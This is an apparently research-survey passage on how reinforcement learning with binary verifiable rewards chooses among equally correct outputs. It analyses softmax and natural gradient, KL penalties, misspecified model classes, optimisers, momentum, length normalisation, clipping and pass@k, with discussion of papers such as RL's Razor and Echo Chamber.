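The idea of interference is older than language-model training. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed that shared parameters can force an agent to learn one thing at a time, even when learning in parallel would be better. In language models, *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports measuring interference between problems. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) finds less conflict between tasks under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, and attributes this to advantages that shrink as training proceeds. The two findings are compatible,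 because reinforcement learning can produce less conflict than supervised fine-tuning and still produce some.

### A small transformer that ends with one path per prompt

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies shared scores in a task with many right answers, which can be counted. The prompt names a source and a target node in a graph, and the model has to write a valid path between them. The paper's theory assumes that the scores for the next node depend only on the target and the current node, so all prompts with the same target share the same scores at each node, wherever their paths started.

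Wang and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 applies once a policy has stopped making invalid moves. From then on, the expected KL divergence from the uniform distribution over valid next nodes to the policy never falls from one update to the next. They summarise this as output diversity continuing to decline after the policy reaches perfect accuracy.

This happens because sampling noise produces a random walk when the update has no baseline. The divergence is a convex function of the scores, so random changes that average to zero raise it on average. The reward formula includes an adjustable constant, chosen in the theorem so that valid paths earn 1 and invalid paths earn 0. With rewards of 0 and −1, the objective would have the same optima, but a policy that produced only valid paths would receive no updates and would keep its split of probability among them.

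They also trained a one-layer transformer on a random graph with 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the number of distinct correct paths among 100 samples kept falling until the model produced one path per pair. Accuracy on unseen pairs declined as the diversity disappeared. With a penalty, the model kept several paths but stayed below full training accuracy. The network is tiny, but the run without a penalty is the case in question, since it trained a neural network on a yes/no reward with no tie-breaker, and it ended close to a point mass on every prompt.

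### When the model class decides the winner

A limited model class can remove the tie. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are accepted and y₃ is rejected, and the model computes their scores as 2θ, θ and 0 from a single parameter θ. At θ = −1 the probabilities are 0.09, 0.245 and 0.665. The success rate J rises with θ, so gradient ascent increases θ without limit and the probability of y₁ approaches 1, even though y₁ started as the least likely output. In the tabular case, softmax gradient ascent would have converged to y₂, and natural gradient would have kept both accepted outputs. Here any method that keeps raising J must end at y₁, because no other policy in the class passes every time.

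*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) analyses models of this kind, in which each action has a fixed list of features and its score is a weighted sum of them. Earlier theoretical work evaluated such models by their approximation error, the distance between the true rewards and the nearest rewards that a weighted sum of the features can express. The paper shows that this error does not determine whether softmax gradient ascent finds the best action. Two of its examples have four actions with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6 and nearly equal approximation errors, 14.2 and 14.3. Gradient ascent finds the best action from any starting point in one example, but gets stuck from some starting points in the other. From the starting point plotted in the paper, it stays at the action with reward 8. Another pair of examples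 shows the same contrast with an approximation error of zero.

Convergence to the optimum depends on whether some weighted sum of the features ranks the actions in the same order as their rewards. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that natural gradient converges to the optimum if and only if the best action still ranks first when the rewards are projected onto what the features can express.

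These theorems don't cover binary rewards directly, because Lin and colleagues assume that no two actions have the same reward. They believe their results would hold without that assumption, but even then a guarantee about reward wouldn't determine how probability is split among the correct outputs. The projection does suggest how a split could arise. In the three-output example, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and the nearest rewards that the single feature can express are 1.2, 0.6 and 0, so the projection ranks y₁ above y₂ even though their actual rewards are equal.

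### Why the filtered model is hard to represent

A policy class is misspecified when it does not contain the target distribution. For the filtered model f, this is a realistic problem. To sample from f one token at a time, a model has to adjust each of the base model's token probabilities by the chance of eventual success:

$$f(\text{token} \mid \text{beginning}) = a(\text{token} \mid \text{beginning}) \cdot \frac{V(\text{beginning} + \text{token})}{V(\text{beginning})}$$

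Here V is the probability that the base model, continuing from that point, writes an output the verifier accepts. For a half-written solution to a hard problem, computing V requires knowing which approaches will succeed. Dymetman cites proofs that for some base models and simple verifiers, no autoregressive model (one that writes token by token) can match the filtered model exactly.

A point mass is much easier to represent, because the model only has to memorise one accepted text and give high probability to its next token at each step. Since a small KL penalty is only a weak tie-breaker, Dymetman argues that a misspecified model will move towards a few memorised outputs. He presents this as a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem.

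### The bigram experiment

Dymetman illustrates the argument with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. Of the 27 possible sequences, the verifier accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. The base model's third token depends on both earlier ones, and about 35% of its sequences pass. The trained policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. Its third token can't depend directly on the first, so it can't represent the filtered model.

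There are so few sequences that Dymetman could compute every gradient exactly. He maximised J − β KL by gradient ascent, with 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The base model is not a bigram model, so a run can only start from a bigram version of it. The results depend on β as follows.

| β | Entropy of the policy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread widely |
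| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 at 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 at 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 at 99.6% |

Under a strong penalty, the policy's entropy is about 3.1, close to the base model's, while the filtered model's is about 2.0. As the penalty weight β shrinks, the success rate approaches 1, but the policy moves far from the filtered model. The total variation distance between them ends near 0.67, even though a direct search found a bigram policy with a distance of about 0.37.

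Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random base models. At β = 0.02, the average success rate was 0.996 and the average distance was 0.70. The average entropy was 0.23 with a spread of 0.27, so at least one run must have kept noticeable probability on more than one sequence.

The comparison with 0.37 shows that the class contains policies closer to the filtered model, but not that these pass reliably. The bigram policy with the smallest forward divergence from the filtered model, for instance, succeeds only 39% of the time. For a bigram policy to pass every time, each second token must go with a single first token, because the third token depends only on the second. A perfect bigram policy can use at most three of the nine accepted sequences, one for each middle token. It might use 000, 111 and 222, or 000, 010 and 020, and it can divide its probability among them in any way.

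Misspecification explains the fall from nine sequences to three, but not from three to one. Among policies restricted to a given set of accepted sequences, the closest to the base model is the one that keeps the base model's proportions, and adding accepted sequences to the set brings it closer. A policy that uses 000, 111 and 222 in those proportions always passes and has a smaller KL divergence than the point mass on 000, so it scores higher for every β above zero. From Dymetman's figures, its distance from the filtered model would be about 0.49, and it would score about 0.04 higher than the point mass at β = 0.1 and 0.004 higher at β = 0.01. The policy he found at β = 0.2 is close to it. The runs at smaller β missed a better policy in their own model class, so the path of the optimisation must explain the fall from three sequences to one.

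This experiment uses a small but nonzero penalty. The limit of three sequences also holds exactly at β = 0, because it depends only on the verifier and the model class. The further concentration on one sequence is less certain at β = 0. Without the penalty, the three-sequence policy and the point mass have the same objective value, so nothing in the objective counteracts the concentration, but Dymetman did not report a run at that setting.

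### Collapse in a class that contains the filtered model

In his Remark 4.1, Dymetman lets the policy's third token depend on both earlier tokens. The resulting model class contains the filtered model, so misspecification can't cause any collapse. The policy still collapses when gradient ascent starts from the base model and β is small. Early in training, the success rate has a much steeper gradient than the penalty, so the policy concentrates before the penalty has much effect. Starting instead from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduces the collapse.

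The final policy therefore depends on the path training takes, the objective and the model class. Dymetman describes the collapsed region as a basin, but in this larger class training can't stay stuck there permanently. When each token has a separate score after each prefix, the penalised objective's only stationary point at finite scores is its optimum.

Recovery is slow because, under softmax gradient ascent, the penalty acts very weakly on outputs that have become rare. Suppose each output has its own score, and two accepted outputs were equally likely under the base model, but one has fallen to 0.1%. At β = 0.01, another 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 would raise its probability by only about a tenth, to 0.11%. A warm start helps because the rare outputs still have enough probability for the penalty to act on them.

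### A theorem that favours high entropy

*Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, by Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It proves that a simple actor-critic method with no regulariser or added exploration stays within a fixed KL divergence of the most spread-out optimal policy.

The setting is a problem with many successive decisions, finitely many states and k actions. A list of features describes each state, and the policy is a softmax over linear functions of those features. The theorem also assumes that rewards and state transitions are linear in the features, and that some optimal policy can get from every state to every other. All weights start at zero, so the initial policy is uniform. Each round of the algorithm has two parts:

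- The critic follows the current policy along one continuing trajectory and estimates Q, the expected future reward of each action in each state.
- The actor adds a small multiple θ of the estimated Q to each action's score.

Call the most spread-out optimal policy π̄. In every state it gives equal probability to all optimal actions. The theorem states that, with high probability, every policy along the way satisfies

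$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_i) \;\le\; \ln k + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards and the divergence is an average over the states that π̄ visits. The proof is an induction:

1. The initial policy is uniform, so its divergence from π̄ is at most ln k.
2. Each actor step lowers the divergence in proportion to how far the current policy's value falls short of the optimum. Only the finite step size and errors in the critic's estimates can raise it.
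3. While the divergence stays bounded, the policy keeps visiting all the states, so the critic's estimates stay accurate.
4. Accurate estimates keep the accumulated errors below 1/(1 − γ)², so the bound also holds after the next step.

This doesn't contradict the concentration under softmax gradient ascent, because the actor uses a different update, which in the tabular case is natural gradient. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves an opposite result for REINFORCE and GRPO, which collapse to a single output without a KL penalty. The proof relies on the expected increase in a score growing with the score itself, which doesn't happen for tied outputs under natural gradient.

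The preference for high entropy also depends on the uniform start, as it does in Müller and Cayci's theorem. The lemma behind step 2 still holds if we replace π̄ with any optimal policy, the uniform start with any starting policy, and ln k with the initial divergence. For a single prompt with a binary reward, we can therefore start from a base model and measure the divergence from the filtered model. The initial divergence is then log(1/J₀), or 0.69 in the five-output example, and by the same argument, the policy stays near the filtered model.

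The bound is also loose. With five actions, three of them optimal, it is tightest as γ approaches 0, where it tends to ln 5 + 1 ≈ 2.61 nats. A policy that gives one optimal action 99.2% probability and the other two 0.4% each satisfies even this limit. At γ = 0.9 the bound exceeds 100 nats and allows far more extreme concentration. When several actions are optimal, the theorem therefore rules out a point mass, but it allows a policy so concentrated that any ordinary sample would contain only one action.

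The critic also removes most of the sampling noise that separates tied outputs in GRPO. GRPO updates only from the few outputs in each group, whereas the critic estimates Q for every action, including those the policy rarely takes. The number of critic steps per actor update grows faster than the square of the number of actor updates. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantee needs a trajectory of 1/ε¹⁶ steps to come within ε of the optimal value, which is 10¹⁶ steps for ε = 0.1.

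## Experiments that vary the starting model, the optimiser or the loss

These calculations don't carry over directly to a large language model. To learn what determines which solution training reaches, researchers have to keep the reward fixed, change one factor and train again. Many such comparisons report only accuracy, which can't distinguish between policies that earn the same expected reward.

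### The pretraining mixture

Developers rarely disclose what their base models were pretrained on, which makes it hard to say why a run favours one style of solution. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mathematical text plus up to three sets of solved problems. Each set has a recognisable format. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions use plain language.

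They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The default KL coefficient was 0.001, and setting it to 0 gave similar results. The models' outputs usually converged on one format within the first pass through the problems, but which format depended on the mixture and the model's size.

| Model | Solved problems in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | Format that took over |
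|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | All three sets | TinyGSM most accurate | TinyGSM |
| 1B | All three sets | Plain language least common, TinyGSM more accurate | Plain language |
| 150M | TinyGSM, 4 copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150M | TinyGSM, 8 copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares, TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1B | TinyGSM, 4 copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Not stated | OpenMathInstruct1 |

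Formats with different accuracies aren't tied in expected reward, so ordinary optimisation explains part of these results. If a model had only two formats and each kept its initial accuracy, exact gradient ascent would always move probability to the more accurate one, even if it started with a small share. That fits the third row but not the fourth, where the less accurate format became dominant and the final accuracy was lower than with four copies. Accuracy within a format also changes during training, and a format that improves quickly can overtake one that starts ahead. Zhao and colleagues suggest something similar for the larger model, which has more capacity to solve problems in plain language.

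The same paper reports a smaller observation that is closer to a pure tie. A 150M model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first used two kinds of quotation mark around docstrings, then settled on one during reinforcement learning. Python runs the code identically either way, so the choice did not directly affect the reward.

The main text of *Echo Chamber* reports no repeats with different random seeds. However, GRPO runs from the four-copy and eight-copy models ended with the same winners as PPO, which makes luck in the sampling a less likely explanation for the reversal. This agreement can't rule out luck in pretraining, since both algorithms started from the same two models. An early lead can also be misleading. In one GRPO run, the model seemed about to settle on plain language, then switched to TinyGSM while its accuracy briefly collapsed.

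Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which samples 64 solutions per problem, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the base model on them. The shift towards one format was mild, which they attribute to restarting from the base model in every round. Another possible cause is that they removed duplicates from the training set, so a solution sampled twenty times counted no more than one sampled once.

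With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the ideal optimum is nearly the same as the filtered model, which would have kept both formats. If the two formats in the third row had been equally accurate, the filtered model would have split its correct answers between them 69 to 31. The PPO run ended with almost all its output in the format that started at 28%.

### The claim that reinforcement learning stays close to the base model

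That outcome is in tension with the well-known claim in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) that, among all the ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours the one closest in KL to the original model. The paper attributes this to on-policy training, in which the model learns from samples of its current policy.

Their experiments suit the question because they used a binary reward and no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed answers. DeepSeek-R1 wrote those answers for mathematics, and GPT-4o wrote them for chemistry. Across dozens of runs per method, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities as they improved on the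 new task. The supervised models lost much more at the same level of new-task performance.

KL(a‖π), the divergence from the base model a to the trained policy π, predicted forgetting when measured on the new task. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 71% of the variance in forgetting for the language models and 96% in a small image task called ParityMNIST. In that task, the network receives an image of a handwritten digit, and any digit of the same parity counts as correct. For a picture of a 4, the accepted outputs are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

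To find out which feature of reinforcement learning mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the current policy | REINFORCE with reward 1 or 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed data from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

The two on-policy methods behaved alike and stayed closer to the base model than the other two. This is good evidence that on-policy sampling, rather than learning from mistakes, explains the smaller distance in that task. But a method can stay closer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning does without reaching the closest optimum. In the five-output example, the point mass on y₂ is 1.51 nats from the base model. That is closer than a model trained to imitate an outside teacher who always writes y₁ (2.30 nats), but more than twice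 as far as the filtered model (0.69 nats).

An experiment on ParityMNIST directly tests whether reinforcement learning reaches the correct solution closest to the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues computed an "oracle" distribution, the closest to the base model among those that are always correct, and used it to label data for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. The paper presents this as confirmation that distance from the base model determines forgetting. The result also suggests that reinforcement learning had not reached the closest solution.

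The paper's formula for the oracle minimises KL(a‖q), which is infinite for every q that is always correct, because the base model gives wrong labels some probability. If we leave out the wrong labels or reverse the divergence, the minimiser is the filtered model.

### Where the theorem fails

*RL's Razor* also contains a theorem that policy gradient with a binary reward converges to the KL-closest policy among the optimal ones the model can represent. Exact softmax gradient ascent, which converges to a point mass on the likeliest accepted output, is a counterexample. The proof describes training as two alternating operations:

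1. Filter the current policy, by removing rejected outputs and rescaling the rest.
2. Fit a new policy to the filtered one, as closely as the model class permits.

The appendix correctly shows that a policy-gradient step points in the same direction as a gradient step on the fit in operation 2, but the theorem assumes the fit is complete. With a separate score for every output, a complete fit gives the filtered model in one round. A small softmax step instead raises likelier outputs more, and the next round filters this altered policy without referring back to the original proportions.

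A second part of the result allows incomplete fits if the errors over all steps have a finite sum. In the tabular case, the error at each step is at least the remaining failure rate. Under softmax gradient ascent, the failure rate falls no faster than a multiple of 1/t, so the sum is infinite and the condition fails. Under natural gradient, the failure rate falls exponentially, so the sum is finite and the theorem's conclusion holds. In the tabular case, the theorem therefore applies to natural gradient, which the experiments don't use.

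When the model class is restricted, repeated filtering and fitting may not reach the solution closest to the starting model, even if every fit is complete. Suppose an output has two tokens, A or B and then 1 or 2, and only B2 fails. The model must choose the tokens independently and starts with 60% on A and 50% on 1. The closest policy that always passes writes A every time and leaves 1 at 50%, at a divergence of 0.51 nats. But each round of filtering and fitting divides both probabilities by the success rate, so their ratio stays at 6 to 5. The procedure ends with A at 100% and 1 at 83%, at a divergence of 0.75 nats.

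The model class in this example is an exponential family, as the appendix requires. The appendix also assumes that every policy in the class gives every output nonzero probability, and that some policy in the class always passes. No class can satisfy both assumptions if the verifier rejects any output, so the claim needs to include limits of policies, as the example does.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally satisfy the theorem's assumption about the model class. They offer the theorem as an explanation of a bias they had already observed, so the observation doesn't depend on it. The softmax drift would also be hard to see in ParityMNIST. Pretraining drew each label at random from the five accepted digits, so the accepted outputs started with nearly equal shares, and small leads grow slowly.

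### Later tests of the claim

The divergence that predicts forgetting turns out to be a poor measure of the split. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) separates it into parts. Write J₀ and J for the success rates of the base model and the trained policy, q for the split among accepted outputs and ρ for the split among rejected ones:

$$\mathrm{KL}(a\|\pi) = \underbrace{J_0\log\frac{J_0}{J} + (1-J_0)\log\frac{1-J_0}{1-J}}_{\text{change in success rate}} + J_0\,\mathrm{KL}(q_a\|q_\pi) + (1-J_0)\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_a\|\rho_\pi)$$

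In the five-output example at 99% success, the change in success rate contributes 1.61 nats. Natural gradient adds nothing to that, and softmax gradient ascent adds only 0.17 nats, even though 79% of its correct answers are y₂ by then. A researcher who measured only the total could easily miss this concentration on y₂.

For a given success rate, the policy closest to the starting model keeps the relative probabilities among correct responses and among incorrect ones unchanged. *Denser ≠ Better* compares this policy with the result of on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own samples with a version of itself as the teacher. It argues that this method is not biased towards the closest policy, even though it is on-policy. The extra distance from the starting model implies extra forgetting only if the empirical law from *RL's Razor* holds, which *Denser ≠ Better* assumes.

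*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) casts some doubt on that law outside its original setting. It measured the relation between divergence and forgetting for a 7B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model. Larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, as expected, but on BioASQ the correlation was often negative. Each correlation uses only six data points, so neither result is strong.

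*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) challenges the claim that on-policy sampling reduces forgetting. It compares two kinds of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher on either its own text or text from elsewhere. At equal learning rates, the students trained on text from elsewhere (off-policy) forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison, and the learning rate mattered far more than the source of the text. These experiments can't refute the result for reinforcement learning, because distillation supplies a target for every token and a binary verifier doesn't. They do show that sampling from the current policy is not enough by itself to reduce forgetting, and that comparisons need matched learning rates.

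Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that exact softmax gradient ascent can reduce the probability of the best response from at least 1/6 under the base model to an exponentially small value while the expected reward keeps rising. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this if the penalty is weak enough to permit a near-optimal reward.

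Their construction uses graded rewards, so the policy can increase its reward by moving to a good response before it finds the best one. With a binary reward and one prompt, exact gradient ascent always raises the total probability of the accepted set, though individual accepted outputs can still be lost.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose periodically resetting the penalty's reference to the latest policy and strongly penalising distance from it. With a binary reward, the exact solution of each stage between resets multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor. A sequence of exactly solved stages would therefore preserve the split among accepted outputs and follow the natural-gradient path, even though the penalty no longer measures distance from the base model.

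### Adam, SGD and which weights change

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, also divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. In the tabular case, this division could change which optimum training reaches. When the gradients are exact and change slowly, and there is no weight decay, AdamW's steps are about the same size for every parameter. The scores of all accepted outputs then rise at about the same rate, so the ratios between their probabilities hardly change and the policy ends near the filtered model. With the same gradients, SGD moves the policy towards a point mass.

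Sampling weakens the contrast between SGD and AdamW. AdamW would still favour the more probable of two accepted outputs, but less strongly than SGD. For example, if the outputs have probabilities of 1% and 0.1% and the groups contain eight samples, SGD on average raises the score of the first ten times as fast as that of the second, and AdamW about three times as fast.

We can't extend this to a language model by calculation, because the model's weights don't correspond to outputs. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared optimisers in *Do We Need Adam?* by training three models with GRPO on 35,000 mathematics problems for 270 steps. The table gives mean accuracy on six benchmarks with a limit of about 3,000 tokens.

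| Optimiser | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 55.6 | 46.0 | 29.2 |
| AdamW without momentum (RMSProp) | 57.5 | 46.8 | 29.5 |
| SGD | 55.8 | 48.6 | 29.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 47.1 | 48.9 | 27.4 |

SGD had a reputation for failing on large transformers, so it is surprising that it keeps up with AdamW here. The claim that it consistently beats AdamW is weaker than it sounds. Two of the six benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each, so one extra correct AIME answer raises the mean by 0.56 points. SGD's lead on two of the three models is smaller than that, at 0.2 points.

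These accuracies don't show how either optimiser divides probability among correct solutions. They could have been the same if AdamW had retained many solution methods and SGD only one. On a programming task, SGD raised the accuracy of single attempts by 8.7 points, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts by only 1.6 points. A more concentrated policy would produce that pattern, but so would one that had only become more reliable on problems it could already solve.

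Mukherjee and colleagues also found that AdamW changed about 9% of Qwen3-8B's weights, while SGD changed about 0.01%. Such counts may partly reflect the number format used in training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparse updates in their own runs to bfloat16, which rounds away changes of less than a few tenths of a percent. When they repeated the training in a finer format, the model performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

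*The Path Not Taken* (2025) examines how the weight matrices change rather than how many weights change. In agent tasks, where a model acts over many turns and uses tools, reinforcement learning barely changed the matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in each of its main directions. It also rotated the leading directions only slightly. The paper concludes that fine-tuning methods aligned with those directions transfer poorly from supervised training to RLVR.

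These findings constrain how far the weights move, but a small movement can produce very different splits of probability among the accepted outputs. In ParityMNIST, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variance in forgetting, depending on how they measured the change. Measuring the outputs directly is a better way to find out which accepted outputs survive.

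### Momentum

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a weighted average of recent ones. Mukherjee and colleagues found that it did not consistently help. In reinforcement learning, they found almost no alignment between the current gradient and the stored average (a cosine similarity of −0.007, against 0.997 in supervised training). They suggested that the changing policy makes old gradients obsolete.

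Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, offer sampling noise as a different explanation. They analyse natural gradient with a momentum coefficient μ, which sets how slowly old gradients fade. With exact gradients, raising μ within a safe range always speeds up training. With sampled gradients and a learning rate η, the gain from a fixed μ shrinks in proportion to η, while the random variation between runs shrinks only in proportion to √η, so the noise hides the gain at small learning rates. If μ instead rises towards 1 as η falls, so that η/(1 − μ) stays constant, the gain remains and eventually exceeds the noise.

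Momentum coefficients far above the usual 0.9 improved accuracy in tests on Qwen3-4B-Base with three seeds per setting. On Qwen2.5-32B, the mean accuracy after 150 steps was 44.2% without momentum, 44.3% with the usual coefficient and 46.1% with a coefficient of 1 − 10⁻⁹.

The analysis doesn't apply to objectives with tied optima, because its own objective includes a KL penalty and so has a single optimum. Exact natural gradient moves the scores in a straight line towards that optimum, with or without momentum. When training starts from the reference model, the scores of all accepted outputs rise equally, so momentum changes the speed of training but not the relative probabilities of those outputs. The settings for the 4B model imply a KL coefficient of 0.01, so those runs also included a penalty that breaks ties.

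Without the penalty, extreme momentum could matter a great deal. Over 150 steps, momentum with a coefficient of 1 − 10⁻⁹ is effectively a plain average of all the gradients so far. If we ignore AdamW's rescaling, the first batch contributes to every update and has a total weight of 5.6, while the last batch contributes only to the final update and has a weight of 1/150. A chance surplus of one solution in the first batch would therefore have more than 800 times the weight of the same surplus in the last.

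With momentum, GRPO keeps changing a policy for a while after all its outputs pass, which qualifies the earlier conclusion that it stops at that point. The new gradient is zero, but the stored average of past gradients isn't. Wang and colleagues cite a related finding by Fontana and colleagues (2026) that AdamW's accumulated momentum can keep driving updates after clipping has suppressed the current gradient.

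### Length normalisation

Some details of the training loss unintentionally treat equally correct outputs differently. The clearest case is GRPO's division by output length, which Liu and colleagues removed in Dr. GRPO. Suppose three outputs in a group of eight are accepted, so that each of the three has an advantage of 1.29, and two of them are 200 and 800 tokens long. Dividing by length gives each token in the shorter output four times the weight of each token in the longer one.

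| | 200-token output | 800-token output |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per token, with division by length | 0.0065 | 0.0016 |
| Total weight, with division | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Weight per token, without division | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Total weight, without division | 258 | 1,032 |

The version without the division is the neutral one, although the totals make the division look fair and its removal look biased towards long outputs. An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the policy gradient weights every token by the full advantage. The choice between the two solutions happens at the token where they diverge. Both branches get equal weight there each time the model samples them, but dividing by length gives the short solution's branch four times as much weight as the long one's.

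The effect reverses for wrong answers. Each token in a wrong answer of 800 tokens receives a quarter of the penalty it would in one of 200. Dividing by length therefore favours short correct answers and long wrong ones.

Suppose the two accepted outputs start at 25% each, a rejected output of 800 tokens has the other 50%, and we apply natural gradient with each advantage divided by length. The division moves the split between the accepted outputs from 50 to 50, where natural gradient would otherwise keep it, to about 80 to 20 in favour of the short output. The split stops there because all advantages go to zero as the failures disappear. Under softmax gradient ascent, the short output's lead would keep growing towards a point mass.

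Length normalisation thus influences which optimum is reached by changing the path of training. Unlike a KL penalty, it does not distinguish between two policies that already pass every time. It also can't explain the language-model results in *RL's Razor*, since those runs used the Dr. GRPO loss, which omits it.

### Token limits

A limit on output length can remove solutions from the accepted set. If generation stops before the final answer, the verifier rejects the output, however good the reasoning was. With a limit of 500 tokens, the 800-token solution in the example would count as a failure.

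How often this matters depends on the model. When Mukherjee and colleagues raised the token limit at test time from about 3,000, the limit used in training, to about 8,000, the AdamW-trained Qwen3-8B rose from 55.6% to 69.5%, while the Llama model gained nothing. Many of the Qwen model's correct solutions were evidently too long for the training limit.

Even a generous length limit can break a tie between two methods. Suppose both would always reach the right answer without the limit, but one overruns it 5% of the time. That method then succeeds 95% of the time and the other 100%, so the binary reward favours the shorter one. The limit is therefore part of the verifier, even if the experimenter set it only to control memory use and cost.

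### Clipping and random rewards

The usual clipping limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, so a token at 1% can rise to 1.2%, and one at 80% can rise to 96%. This raises the first token's odds by about a fifth and the second's sixfold. A token that starts above 83% can never reach the limit, because 1.2 times its probability is more than 100%. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, when the new and old probabilities are still equal.

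*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) formalizes this as an upper-clipping bias, in which tokens that are already likely can gain more probability in absolute terms. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion in a simplified model of reasoning as a chain of steps, where each update lowers the probability of hard steps relative to easy ones and PPO's clipping term widens the gap. However, both results are about likely tokens, and a solution can consist of likely tokens after an unlikely first choice.

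Experiments with random rewards could isolate this kind of bias unusually well. If a coin flip determines the reward, every policy has the same expected reward, so all policies are optimal, including those that give wrong answers. Any consistent change must come from the update procedure. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) attributes accuracy gains under random rewards to the clipping bias. On that account, clipping strengthens behaviours the base model already has, and accuracy rises if those behaviours tend to give correct answers.

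*Exploration vs Exploitation* describes the findings on random rewards as conflicting, and examines when random rewards help and whether the clipping bias carries any useful signal. The arithmetic of clipping is certain, but it is unclear whether the bias is large enough to determine which method of solution the model favours in an ordinary run with informative rewards.

### How well researchers have isolated each factor

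Zhao and colleagues varied the starting model by changing its pretraining data, while keeping the reward and the algorithm the same, and found that a different format became dominant. Their evidence does not include repeated pretraining runs or formats of equal accuracy.

The second factor is on-policy sampling. The four-way comparison in *RL's Razor* separates its effect from that of learning on wrong answers, but it measures distance from the starting model and forgetting, not how probability is split among correct answers. The distillation results suggest that the effect of on-policy sampling depends on the setting.

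The direction of the effects of length normalisation and token limits follows from the loss or the verifier, so it needs less experimental support. The size of these effects in a large model still has to be measured. The effect of clipping is less certain because the experiments meant to reveal it disagree.

The evidence on whether the optimiser affects which optimal policy training reaches is among the weakest. Researchers have replaced SGD with AdamW and varied momentum while keeping everything else fixed, but they compared accuracies, which are the same for all tied policies.

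The last factor to consider for language models is the random seed. Lochab and colleagues' 20-token policy remains the clearest demonstration that chance alone can determine which optimum training reaches. The momentum experiments used three seeds per setting, and their results show how much accuracy varies between runs. An experimenter could use the same runs to check whether the model learns the same methods with every seed.

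## Coverage in trained models and the effect of adding a tie-breaker

Researchers usually test whether training has narrowed a model's range of solutions by sampling many attempts at each problem. They report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and treat the score at large k as a measure of coverage.

### What pass@k measures

On a single problem, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − J)^k, so a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. Pass@k depends on the success rate J but not on the split q, so a model that always writes one solution has the same pass@k as a model that chooses among thousands if their success rates are equal. If pass@k falls, J must therefore have fallen on at least one problem.

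Benchmarks average pass@k over many problems, and this average can fall while accuracy rises. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves eight of them 90% of the time and the other two 0.1% of the time. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 72%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 81%. The drop comes from the two problems the model now rarely solves, and its solutions to the other eight could be varied or identical.

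Narrowing on the training problems can still lower pass@k on new ones. Suppose algebra and geometry both work on every training problem, but 60% of the test problems require algebra and 40% require geometry. A model that picks each method half the time and a model that always uses algebra both pass every training problem, so they are tied. On the test problems, the first has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@64 of almost 100%, while the second scores 60% on both. The second model would get the same scores if training had instead damaged its ability to do geometry, so pass@k alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

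### Base models overtake their trained versions

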